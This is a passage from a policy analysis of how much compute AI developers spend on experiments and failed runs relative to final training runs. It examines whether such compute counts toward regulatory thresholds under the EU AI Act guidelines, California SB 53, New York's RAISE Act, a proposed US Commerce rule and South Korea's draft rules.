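| MiniMax, 2024–25 | 22.6% | 4.4 | Dollars | The same as for OpenAI |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | 5.6 | Chip-hours | Experiments and failed runs at every stage, but not data generation |
| OLMo models to early 2025 | 66.5% | 1.5 | Electricity | Experiments and failed runs, but not six unreleased models |
| SmolLM3 | 63.2% | 1.6 | Chip-hours | Ablations, one abandoned run and debugging, but nothing from post-training |

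Morrison and colleagues point out that Olmo 3 falls within the range for the three companies and take this as corroboration. The match offers some support because the methods are so different, but the other two open projects fall far outside the range, which weakens it. Both of those projects were simpler, so the ratio may depend heavily on how much a developer is trying to work out for the first time.

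### From dollars and chip-hours to operations

A threshold counts operations, and the number of operations a company gets per dollar varies. Denain and Wu warn that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail, and engineers stop to debug, so the company pays for hours that yield few operations.

The effect is easy to work out. Let s be the final runs' share of spending, and let r be the operations per dollar in all other work, divided by the operations per dollar in final runs. The multiplier in FLOP is then:

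1 + r × (1 − s) ÷ s

For OpenAI, (1 − s) ÷ s is 0.904 ÷ 0.096, or about 9.4. If other work got half as many operations per dollar, the multiplier would be 1 + 0.5 × 9.4, or 5.7.

| Company | r = 1 (equally efficient) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 10.4 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | 8.1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| MiniMax | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

So the multiplier can fall by two-thirds without any change in spending. At r = 0.25, final runs would still be a minority of OpenAI's operations but slightly more than half of MiniMax's.

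If experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, the gap between development and final runs is smaller in operations than in dollars or chip-hours, because an hour on a poorly used chip adds fewer operations than an hour on a busy one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* cites the same warning from Denain and Wu but wrongly concludes that the gap would be even larger in operations.

How much it narrows depends on r, which nobody has measured directly. The open records suggest that r is not always far below 1, at least while the experiments are running. Hugging Face's standard ablation trained a model of 1 billion parameters at 42,000 tokens per second per chip, which is about 6 × 10^9 × 42,000 ≈ 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. The main run trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens in 276,480 chip-hours. That is about 11,000 tokens per second per chip, or 2.0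 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. The small experiment was, if anything, more efficient. It ran on a single server of eight chips, whereas the main run had to coordinate 384 chips and its hours include some downtime.

The electricity figures for Olmo 3 also support this. Development accounts for 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the energy, so a chip drew on average only about 8% less power during development than during a final run. But power is an imperfect guide to the number of operations performed. In reinforcement learning, the chips generating the model's attempts drew about 600 watts, nearly as much as in pre-training, although generating text usually runs at a much smaller share of a chip's peak speed.

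Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to assume that final runs are efficient. In Olmo 3's final runs, the chips that updated the weights spent about 75% of the time waiting for other chips to finish generating, even after what Morrison and colleagues describe as significant engineering work to avoid this. As developers put more of the final run into reinforcement learning, the run's efficiency may fall towards that of the experiments, which would raise r.

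The values of r near 1 come from records of running jobs, whereas a company's bill also includes hours when no job was running. Those values therefore don't rule out a much lower r for OpenAI's spending.

### How much of this is failed runs?

The data for the three companies show almost nothing about how much compute went into failed runs. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute outside the final runs. Failed runs could account for most of that or hardly any of it, so a multiplier of 10 is not evidence of nine failed attempts.

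The SmolLM3 record comes closest to isolating the compute used by a failure. The restart and debugging took three days on 384 chips and four days on 192, a total of 46,080 chip-hours, or 17% of the main run. The three days were probably the abandoned training itself, since the main run also used 384 chips. They account for 27,648 chip-hours, or 10% of the main run, which is consistent with the token counts. Counting only failed training would therefore raise SmolLM3's total by about 10%, while counting all the recorded work would raise it by 58%.

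The OLMo figures don't separate failed runs, but they do limit how large the failures could have been. The institute's 156 development runs for its 13-billion-parameter model used a total of 116 megawatt-hours. The final run used 230 megawatt-hours, so the development total can't include a full-length attempt that the institute then abandoned. The average development run used about a three-hundredth of the electricity of the final run, and the same is true of the 375 development runs at 7 billion parameters when compared with OLMo 2 7B.

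The computing used to develop Olmo 3 could have included several full-size failed runs. Pre-training development took more than twice the chip-hours of the final pre-training runs. In mid-training and data mixing, development took 39 times as much as the final runs. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to extensive testing of data recipes, so most of that computing probably went to ablations. Repeated failures are an unlikely explanation, because the institute could complete that stage in a few days.

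## Which runs does the European Union count?

Under the European Commission's current guidelines, a developer can leave most failed runs out of the total it compares with the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The clearest exception is a run whose weights go into the released model. But the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of a short phrase in the AI Act, and a court could read that phrase differently.

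### What the Act itself covers

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets the threshold for "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", where "its" refers to the model. "Cumulative" suggests adding up several stages, and "its" suggests that they are stages in the training of one model, but neither word makes clear whether an abandoned run counts.

According to Recital 111, the total includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating *synthetic data* (training data that a model produces). Recitals help courts interpret EU law but create no duties of their own.

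Read literally, the recital gives some support to a whole-project rule. A developer starts every full-size run, including those that later fail, in the hope of getting a capable model. The same is true of a hyperparameter sweep. But the words "the model" weaken the case for that rule, because a run that the developer abandoned and restarted from scratch enhanced weights that no longer exist, and the released model has different ones.

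The European Commission set out its interpretation of the Act in guidelines in July 2025. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission alone enforces this part of it and has committed to basing enforcement on the guidelines. Providers therefore work with the guidelines unless a court disagrees.

### Two meanings of training compute

The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings in the annex to its guidelines. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, it is the cumulative training compute, which also covers other work that made the model more capable. Providers use the cumulative figure to find out whether their model poses systemic risk, so anyone near 10^25 FLOP needs to calculate it.

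This difference can decide whether a model exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model and 4 × 10^22 to generate private training data for it. Only the first figure counts toward the 10^23 threshold, so the model is below it. If both figures were a hundred times larger, the developer would have to add them for the 10^25 threshold, and the total, 1.2 × 10^25, would exceed it.

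The general rule for the cumulative total is that providers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This replaces the recital's test of intention with a test of contribution, which a failed run is much less likely to meet. The Commission then lists examples of compute that providers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
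- purely diagnostic work, such as testing what a model can do
- work that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans"
- training a parent model for *distillation*, in which one model learns from another
- training auxiliary models, such as one that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning
- recalculating intermediate results that a program deleted to save memory

The first exemption favours open developers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, so it does not have to count the compute used to generate the synthetic part. A company that did the same work but kept its data private would have to count it.

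### Discarded samples and failed experiments

The European Commission comes closest to counting failures in its treatment of private synthetic data. Developers often generate many samples and train on only the best. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and selects 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because it was "necessary to create the selected 10". Yet the guidelines exempt experiments in synthetic data generation "that fail and whose results are discarded", on the grounds that they help only through what people learn from them.

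Suppose a developer generates 100 worked answers to mathematics problems. If it trains on any of them, even just one, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. If it discards the whole batch as useless, none of that compute counts, although the amount used is the same.

This distinction can reasonably be defended. Picking the best 10 of 100 samples gives the model better data than picking the best 10 of 20, so the compute used to generate the rejected samples affects the weights by improving the quality of the samples the developer keeps. The useless batch affects the model only through the staff's decision to try something else.

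Counting whole batches is also easier than dividing them up. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry response to an earlier draft, objected that developers rarely use all of a synthetic dataset in the final training data and can't isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep. The Commission's rule counts the whole batch, so developers don't have to isolate that compute, at least within a batch.

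The distinction works less well when the developer is selecting models. Suppose it fine-tunes ten copies of a checkpoint, identical except for the random order of the data, and releases the copy with the highest score. The other nine copies are like the 90 rejected samples, so by the Commission's reasoning the compute for all ten should count. The developer might reply that its staff only used the nine to learn which copy was best, but the rejected samples are likewise only used to learn which samples are good. The guidelines have no example of this kind.

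In principle, the same argument also applies to a developer who finishes two full-size runs and releases the better model. It doesn't apply to Hugging Face's abandoned run for SmolLM3, because the developers carried over only their knowledge of the fault.

The word "humans" also causes trouble. The exemption clearly applies if an engineer looks at the results of 50 small runs and chooses a learning rate. If a program does the same 50 runs and sets the rate automatically, the effect on the model is identical, but no human has learnt anything, so on a literal reading the exemption doesn't apply. As AI systems take over more of the research at companies such as Anthropic, more and more experiments would count under this reading. The Commission probably meant to separate know-how from data and weights, but its wording doesn't quite do that.

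Distillation is harder to reconcile with the general rule. A developer can train a very large model, decide against releasing it, and use its outputs to train a smaller one. The large model then contributes a great deal to the small one's capabilities, and not through lessons that people learned from training it. The developer can still leave out the compute that trained the large model, and needs to count only the compute used to generate any private data that the small model learns from. If the developer had instead started the new model from the large model's weights, all the compute that trained the large model would count.

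So contribution to capabilities doesn't fully explain the list. It is a rough test of whether anything other than know-how passed from a run to the released model. The list also includes some exemptions, made at least partly for convenience. The rough test is enough to decide whether most failed runs count.

### Applying the guidelines to failed runs

| Kind of computing | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? | Why |
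| --- | --- | --- |
| Small scaling experiments | No | They help through what staff learn |
| Ablations and hyperparameter sweeps | No, if people draw the conclusions | The same, but the position is unclear if a program applies the results |
| Steps lost when hardware fails | Unclear, probably not | They add nothing to the final model, but they did update its weights at the time |
| Steps undone after the loss spikes | Unclear, probably not | The same, and staff may also learn from them |
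| Full-size runs restarted from scratch | Probably not | Only the lessons carry over |
| Finished models never released | Usually not, for a later model | The later model has its own weights, but a branch of the same run is a harder case |
| Abandoned runs whose checkpoint goes into a later model | Yes | The later model contains their training |

The last row is the most certain. When a developer merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new model from existing weights, the European Commission expects it to include the compute that trained those weights. For Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, that includes the 2.679 trillion tokens from its unstable run, which took about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP by the parameter formula. All of this compute counts, even though the run was going badly by the end.

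This rule also counts runs that began as experiments. Meta averaged the weights of Llama 3 models trained with different data and settings, so each of those runs counts toward the total. The five specialist versions of the largest K2-Horizon model count for the same reason. These versions share most of their training. A developer would presumably count the shared part once, but the guidelines don't cover this.

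It is much less clear whether training steps that were later undone count. Besides the general rule, the Commission tells providers to include "any compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". A step that a crash later wiped out did temporarily update the parameters. The Commission also treats everything that a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of a single lifecycle, and different stages of development as the same model. On that reading, the lost steps were updates to the model that the developer eventually released. The hardware formula in the annex supports this, since it uses the chips' total "duration of use", which includes time spent on steps that had to be repeated.

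However, lost steps added nothing to the final model's capabilities. If engineers lowered the learning rate after a loss spike, the discarded steps helped only because the engineers learnt from them. The Commission's exemption for recalculating intermediate results also shows that it doesn't want to count every operation the chips perform. Those recalculations duplicate earlier work, as do the steps repeated after a crash.

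Leaving out steps that were rolled back fits the general rule better than counting them, but counting them is safer for a provider just under the threshold. Automatic rollbacks also slightly weaken the case for leaving these steps out, because they may not involve a human lesson. There was none when the K2-Horizon team's software detected a spike and restarted training without help.

The same uncertainty affects discarded branches. Bison, the version that Marin replaced near the end, shared every stage but the last with the released model. Bison's last stage would add about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP if the two are one model in the Commission's sense, because it would be an update to that model, but it would add nothing if only contributions to the released weights count. A full-size run that starts again from random weights avoids this problem. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Is the AI Act any clearer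 with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), reads the guidelines as treating a new large pre-training run by the same provider as the start of a new model, so the abandoned attempt would belong to a different model.

### Why the 30% margin doesn't settle the matter

The 30% margin applies to the figure a provider reports, so a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper end of that range is over the threshold. The European Commission says it allows the margin because compute is hard to estimate precisely, for example before training is complete, and it expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

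The margin is large enough to hide most undone steps, but counting the whole project's compute would add far more. Multiplying the final run by 3.4, the lowest of the illustrative figures for OpenAI in the previous section, adds 240%. With that multiplier, a whole-project rule would bring in models whose final runs used as little as 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

The margin allows for error in measuring the right quantity, but it doesn't permit providers to leave out compute they should count. The estimate must still be the provider's best judgement, and it can't be if the provider knowingly omits such compute.

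### When a developer abandons a run above the threshold

Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act's drafters assumed that developers would know early, because large runs take a lot of planning. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider has to monitor its compute throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission if the total will exceed the threshold.

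Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed a similar point, when the developer commits resources to pre-training. They also wanted more clarity on how certain a developer has to be that the model will qualify. Under the Commission's guidelines, notification may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to qualify, which is still open to some interpretation.

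Excluding failed runs makes this early estimate possible, since a developer can't know in advance how many there will be.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it intends to sell in the EU. It should notify the Commission before or soon after training starts. The run goes badly, and the developer abandons it at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines make no exception to the duty to notify for runs that later fail. A provider that doesn't notify risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk anyway.

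The developer then trains a replacement from scratch with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. On the most natural reading of the guidelines, the abandoned run doesn't count towards the replacement, so the replacement is below the threshold. But if the developer had started the replacement from a checkpoint that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach, the total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer would have to notify the Commission about the second model too.

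The developer's duties for the abandoned model itself are unsettled. According to the European Commission, a model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it meets the condition, and the duties to assess risks and protect the model from theft last for its whole lifecycle. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its definition of a provider refers to someone who places a model on the market. A developer that never released the abandoned model could therefore argue that it was never the provider of a general-purpose model. *EU Commission* (2025), by lawyers at Orrick, notes that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, had promised to clarify how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation.

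Little is left to protect or test if the developer deletes the weights, but that argument is weaker if the developer keeps them and uses the model. In its FAQ, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others.

A developer that does want to release a disappointing model can contest its classification. It can submit actual or forecast benchmark scores to show that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but it carries the burden of proof, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will consider, among other things, how far the model's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The counting rule therefore matters even for models that exceed the threshold with or without failed runs, since adding those runs would make a weak model look more like a leading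 one.

The provider must give the total to two significant figures in its notification and describe how it estimated it. With a 30% margin, a figure such as 2.3 × 10^25 covers a range from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. The provider makes the estimate itself, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU has no independent technical means of checking it.

### How the April 2025 draft drew the line

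The AI Office had proposed a different test three months earlier in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The proposal counted activities that were part of a model's training or fed directly into it. It excluded work done before the large pre-training run, including research and development, prototyping, "smaller test runs, and hyperparameter tuning".

The draft was clearer about the most common experiments. A developer could see at once that a sweep didn't count, whether an engineer or a program acted on the result. The final guidelines no longer include sweeps or test runs in the list of exclusions, so a developer has to work out that they fall under the exclusion for lessons learnt by humans.

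But the draft worked less well for later experiments, whereas the final test applies at every stage. Hugging Face ran some of its ablations on SmolLM3 from a checkpoint 7 trillion tokens into the main run, so those were plainly not "prior to" it. About 59% of the development chip-hours for Olmo 3 went into stages that follow the bulk of pre-training, such as mid-training and reinforcement learning. Some of those experiments may have taken place before the main run started, but a test based on timing would have left it unclear whether the rest counted.

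The draft did not mention abandoned full-size runs, which are hard to describe as "smaller test runs". In it, the AI Office described models from separate large pre-training runs as "distinct models", which would have helped clarify how to treat abandoned runs. The final guidelines omit that phrase, although Clifford Chance's reading leads to the same conclusion.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
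| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test for excluding experiments | Done before the large pre-training run | Help only through lessons learnt by humans |
| Synthetic data | Counted, with reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical | Counted, discarded samples included, unless publicly accessible |
| Accuracy | Approximations that change the result by less than 5% are acceptable | Within 30% overall |
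| Estimate before training starts | Pre-training compute only | Cumulative training compute |

Industry's objections were mostly unrelated to failed runs, and the exclusion of early experiments already suited developers. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* called on the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count and raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, preferably before the rules took effect in August 2025. It also said that there was no standard way to measure training compute, so companies' figures might not be comparable. AFME, a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, was worried about compute being the sole test of whether a model is general-purpose.

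The Commission kept the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations and still counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless that data is public. Meeting the compute test for general-purpose models is now an indication, rather than a presumption, that a model is general-purpose. The Commission also widened the error margin for compute estimates, which gives companies some of the flexibility they wanted on measurement.

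### Changes since July 2025

The counting rule appears unchanged in late 2026. In May 2026 the European Commission's page for the guidelines still offered the July 2025 version. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, began to apply on 27 July 2026. The changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* mainly concern deadlines for high-risk systems, overlaps with other laws and a ban on apps that create fake nude images. None of them affects the 10^25 threshold or how providers count compute towards it. The same article dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, probably a slip for 18 July 2025. *Beyond Training*, a paper from September 2026, also lists the threshold as in force at 10^25.

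The Commission must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary. It can also amend or withdraw the guidelines in light of experience or court rulings.

Enforcement has started, but not on this point, as far as the public record shows. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring, and the other covered copyright and summaries of training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, took the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk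 criteria.

Companies may have to defend those checks years later. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Several kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. A provider that left a large abandoned run out of its total would therefore have good reason to keep the logs showing what happened to the weights.

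## Which runs do American and South Korean rules count?

California and New York count the run that produced a model and any training that followed, which probably leaves out abandoned attempts. But both states regulate developers who have only started to train a large enough model, so a failed run can still bring its developer under the law. South Korea's draft rules count all training-related computing but allow exclusions for computing that did little for the model's performance.

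### What counts towards California's threshold

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. That quantity "shall include" the computing used in "the original training run" and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

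The definition doesn't mention earlier experiments and is hard to read as covering them. "Run" is singular, and everything else the definition lists comes after that run. The computing must also have trained the model in question, and a sweep of small models trains only those models. A lawyer who wanted to count earlier experiments could still point to the word "include", which courts often treat as introducing examples rather than a complete list.

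The word "original" could be confusing when a developer restarts training from scratch. The definition contrasts the original run with later changes to "a preceding foundation model", which suggests that the original run is the one that created the released model's base. For Hugging Face's SmolLM3, that would be the restart, although the abandoned run came first and so was the original in everyday language. SmolLM3 is far too small for the law to apply, but the same thing could happen with a larger model.

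The result is different if the developer reuses the weights. Suppose it abandons a run after 7 × 10^25 FLOP, changes the design, loads the old weights and trains for another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as Marin did on a much smaller scale. The developer could describe this as one run with a change partway through, or as a material modification of an earlier model. Either way, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the model above the threshold. The EU guidelines also count the compute used to train reused weights.

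California may be stricter than the EU about steps that a crash or rollback wipes out. The European Commission's main test is whether computing contributed to the model's capabilities, which lost steps didn't do. California has no such test and counts "computing for the original training run", and repeating 250 steps after a crash is still computing for that run. A developer whose final model reflects 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but who repeated 10% of the steps, would have used about 1.05 × 10^26. California's definition also lacks an equivalent of the Commission's 30% margin, so this developer would need a good argument that the lost steps didn't train the model.

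The total can also grow after a model's release. Cooley points out that post-training could push a model over the threshold even if its pre-training didn't. A developer who keeps improving the same model with reinforcement learning therefore has to keep adding that compute to the total, but can probably leave out the compute used on any new model that it starts from random weights and abandons.

### Duties that begin before a run succeeds

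California regulates developers as well as models, and a developer can be covered before it has used enough computing to pass the threshold. The law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing.

Suppose a company plans a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and abandons it at 3 × 10^25. It most likely became a frontier developer when it started the run. It might argue that it never initiated the training of a frontier model, because none of its models was trained with more than 10^26 operations. But that reading would give the words "initiated" and "intends to use" almost no effect, and courts tend to avoid such readings. The company's earlier ablations wouldn't have made it a frontier developer, since it never intended to use more than 10^26 operations on any of those small models.

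Becoming a frontier developer creates few duties for a company that releases nothing. The company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a frontier model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. It must also report critical safety incidents involving its own frontier models. Weights from a run abandoned at 3 × 10^25 FLOP arguably aren't a frontier model, but weights from a run abandoned at 1.1 × 10^26 would be. If someone stole the weights from the larger run and the theft led to a death or injury, the company would have 15 days to report it.

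Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. An abandoned run could therefore matter a good deal to a large company attempting its first frontier model, but less to one that already has a frontier model and so needs a framework anyway.

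The law isn't entirely clear even for the newcomer. The framework has to apply to the company's "frontier models", and a company that deleted its only attempt may not have any. The definition of a frontier developer also has no end date, so on a literal reading a company that once started such a run remains a frontier developer indefinitely.

California's Department of Technology has to review these definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Counting only the final run does well on the first two criteria but is harder to verify, since outsiders can check total chip-hours more easily than which runs failed. The department can only recommend a change, which the Legislature would have to make.

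### New York's two definitions

New York legislators originally came closer to writing a final-run rule. The version they passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and its "compute cost" exceeded $100 million. The act defined compute cost as the price of the computing used in "the final training run of a model", at average published cloud prices when training began.

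Failed runs therefore didn't count towards the cost, but the reference to a final run didn't apply to the 10^26 operations, which could have affected which models the law covered. At Epoch AI's example price of $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, $100 million buys about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer might use 6 × 10^25 FLOP on the final run and 5 × 10^25 on everything before it. The final run alone would cost about $135 million, so the model would meet the cost test, but it would meet the operations test only if the earlier runs counted.

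A court could have read the operations test as including earlier runs or as excluding them. The legislators specified the final run for cost but not for operations, so they may have meant the operations test to be wider. But it would be odd for the two halves of one definition to measure different amounts of computing, and "trained using" doesn't naturally cover runs that trained something else.

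The 2025 version was clearer about developers. It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in compute costs on training frontier models. Compute cost meant the cost of final runs, so if a company abandoned three attempts at $90 million each before training a successful model, those attempts wouldn't have counted toward the $100 million.

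A commenter on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a blog post about the bill, quoted a clause from an earlier draft that also covered anyone who "sets out to train" a frontier model that would make them a large developer "if completed as planned". That clause isn't in the version that passed. Under the June 2025 text, a company that gave up early on its first large run would have had no duties. If it abandoned the run after passing both thresholds, it would have been less clear whether it "has trained" a frontier model.

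The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word. It drops the earlier cost test and the phrase "final training run". This is weak evidence that legislators wanted to count failed runs, because they were adopting California's definition as a whole. But starting a large enough run now makes someone a frontier developer in New York too.

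The amendment also removed a rule about distillation that could have mattered for unreleased models. Under the 2025 version, if a developer used its own unreleased frontier model to train a smaller one, the smaller model would have been covered as long as its own compute cost more than $5 million. Now the smaller model is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, but the developer is still a frontier developer because it trained the larger one.

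Unlike California's law, New York's version covers only frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It wouldn't apply to a model that a company trained and abandoned in Texas if nobody worked on it or used it in New York. Within the state, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Because the rule covers development, the company may have to file before it knows whether the run will succeed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

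New York can also settle the remaining questions more easily, because a new office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the law. Those regulations could explain how to treat repeated steps or merged models. The office would have less freedom to add every failed run, since its regulations must fit the statute's definition.

### Whether the state laws will last

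The federal government may try to displace both laws. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (April 2026), by the law firm DWT, says the California and New York laws could be prime targets. It also says the White House's National Policy Framework for AI calls for federal law to pre-empt, or override, state law, including state laws on "AI development".

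The executive order doesn't itself repeal either law, which would take an act of Congress or a successful court challenge. A federal law could also influence California's count without overriding it, because the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

### Thresholds on a run and thresholds on a model

Both state laws measure the computing used to develop a model. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed measuring each run separately instead, which would have made a failed run reportable on its own.

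The proposal came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required the department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The threshold applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The required information included "ongoing or planned activities related to training", so a company couldn't wait to see whether a run worked before reporting it. The order didn't specify whether a model's total included earlier attempts.

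The US Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required a quarterly notification from anyone "conducting any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months. This would have applied even if the run failed or the model was never released, so a run that diverged after 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would have been reportable.

The rule didn't provide for adding runs together, so failed runs that were each below the threshold would have gone unreported, however many there were. It defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". That definition is broad enough to include an ablation, but no ordinary ablation comes close to 10^26 operations.

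The definition left it unclear where one run ends and another begins. It gave pre-training and fine-tuning as examples of training but didn't explain whether successive stages of one model are one run or several. A restart from a checkpoint raises the same question. The following invented cases show how the two kinds of threshold can give different results:

| What the developer does | Threshold on a model (California and New York) | Threshold on a run (Commerce proposal) |
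| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-trains with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning | Above it, at 1.2 × 10^26 | Above it only if both stages are one run |
| Abandons a run at 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, then trains and releases a new model with 8 × 10^25 | The released model is below it, but the abandoned one is above it | The abandoned run is reportable, but the second isn't |
| Abandons two runs of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then trains and releases a new model with 9 × 10^25 | Probably below it | Below it |

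The department wanted to know what American companies were doing so that it could judge the state of the defence industry. A threshold on individual runs suited that purpose, because a large failed run shows what a company is doing even if the model is useless. A law about the risks of released models has less reason to single out a run whose weights no longer exist.

If a company notified the department of a planned run and then cancelled it, the company would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. The department could also have sent detailed questions after a notification, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

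The proposal would also have required companies to report any closely networked cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 chips at 10^15 each. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster takes about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Its owner would have had to report it even if every run on it crashed in the first week. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

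President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. Days earlier, the department had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, export controls that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. The framework would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. A failed run would have mattered under the framework only if the developer had kept a checkpoint above the threshold and wanted to send it abroad. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

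The California Legislature's first attempt at a frontier AI law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), applied its threshold to individual models. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to meet some requirements, including cybersecurity and the ability to shut a model down, before training began, even if the run later failed.

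A proposed amendment to SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and then convened the working group whose recommendations preceded SB 53, according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025). Under SB 53, the Legislature kept the power to change the definition.

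### South Korea's test of contribution

South Korea has drafted the most explicit rule outside the EU on computation that didn't help the final model. All training-related computation counts towards the cumulative total, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but computation that didn't substantially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance may be left out. The Ministry of Science and ICT consulted on the rule in 2026 as part of a notice explaining the safety duties in the country's AI Basic Act. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, quotes the provision in its August response.

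BSA lists three conditions for the duties to apply: at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, use of the most advanced technology, and a risk of widespread and significant effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A draft of the decree that sets the threshold referred to "cumulative computation used for learning", according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Like the EU's wording, that phrase leaves it unclear whether failed runs count.

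The decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology closes consultation*. The government approved a revised decree in July. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists changes to matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups, but none to the threshold.

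Under the draft notice, a full-size run that a developer abandons and restarts from scratch looks easy to exclude, since its weights don't contribute to the released model. Training steps lost in a crash should be excludable for the same reason. But the default is to count such compute, so to exclude it, a developer would probably need records showing that it didn't contribute to the released model.

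Successful experiments are harder to exclude. An ablation that finds a better mixture of data improves the final model's performance, perhaps substantially. The EU guidelines exclude such work because it helps only through lessons that people learn, but the Korean provision, as BSA quotes it, has no such exception. Read literally, it could count the experiments that worked and exclude the ones that failed. But failed experiments may also improve the final model. Hugging Face used a smaller share of code after a test with 25% code lowered benchmark scores, and that bad result may have improved the released model as much as a good one would have.

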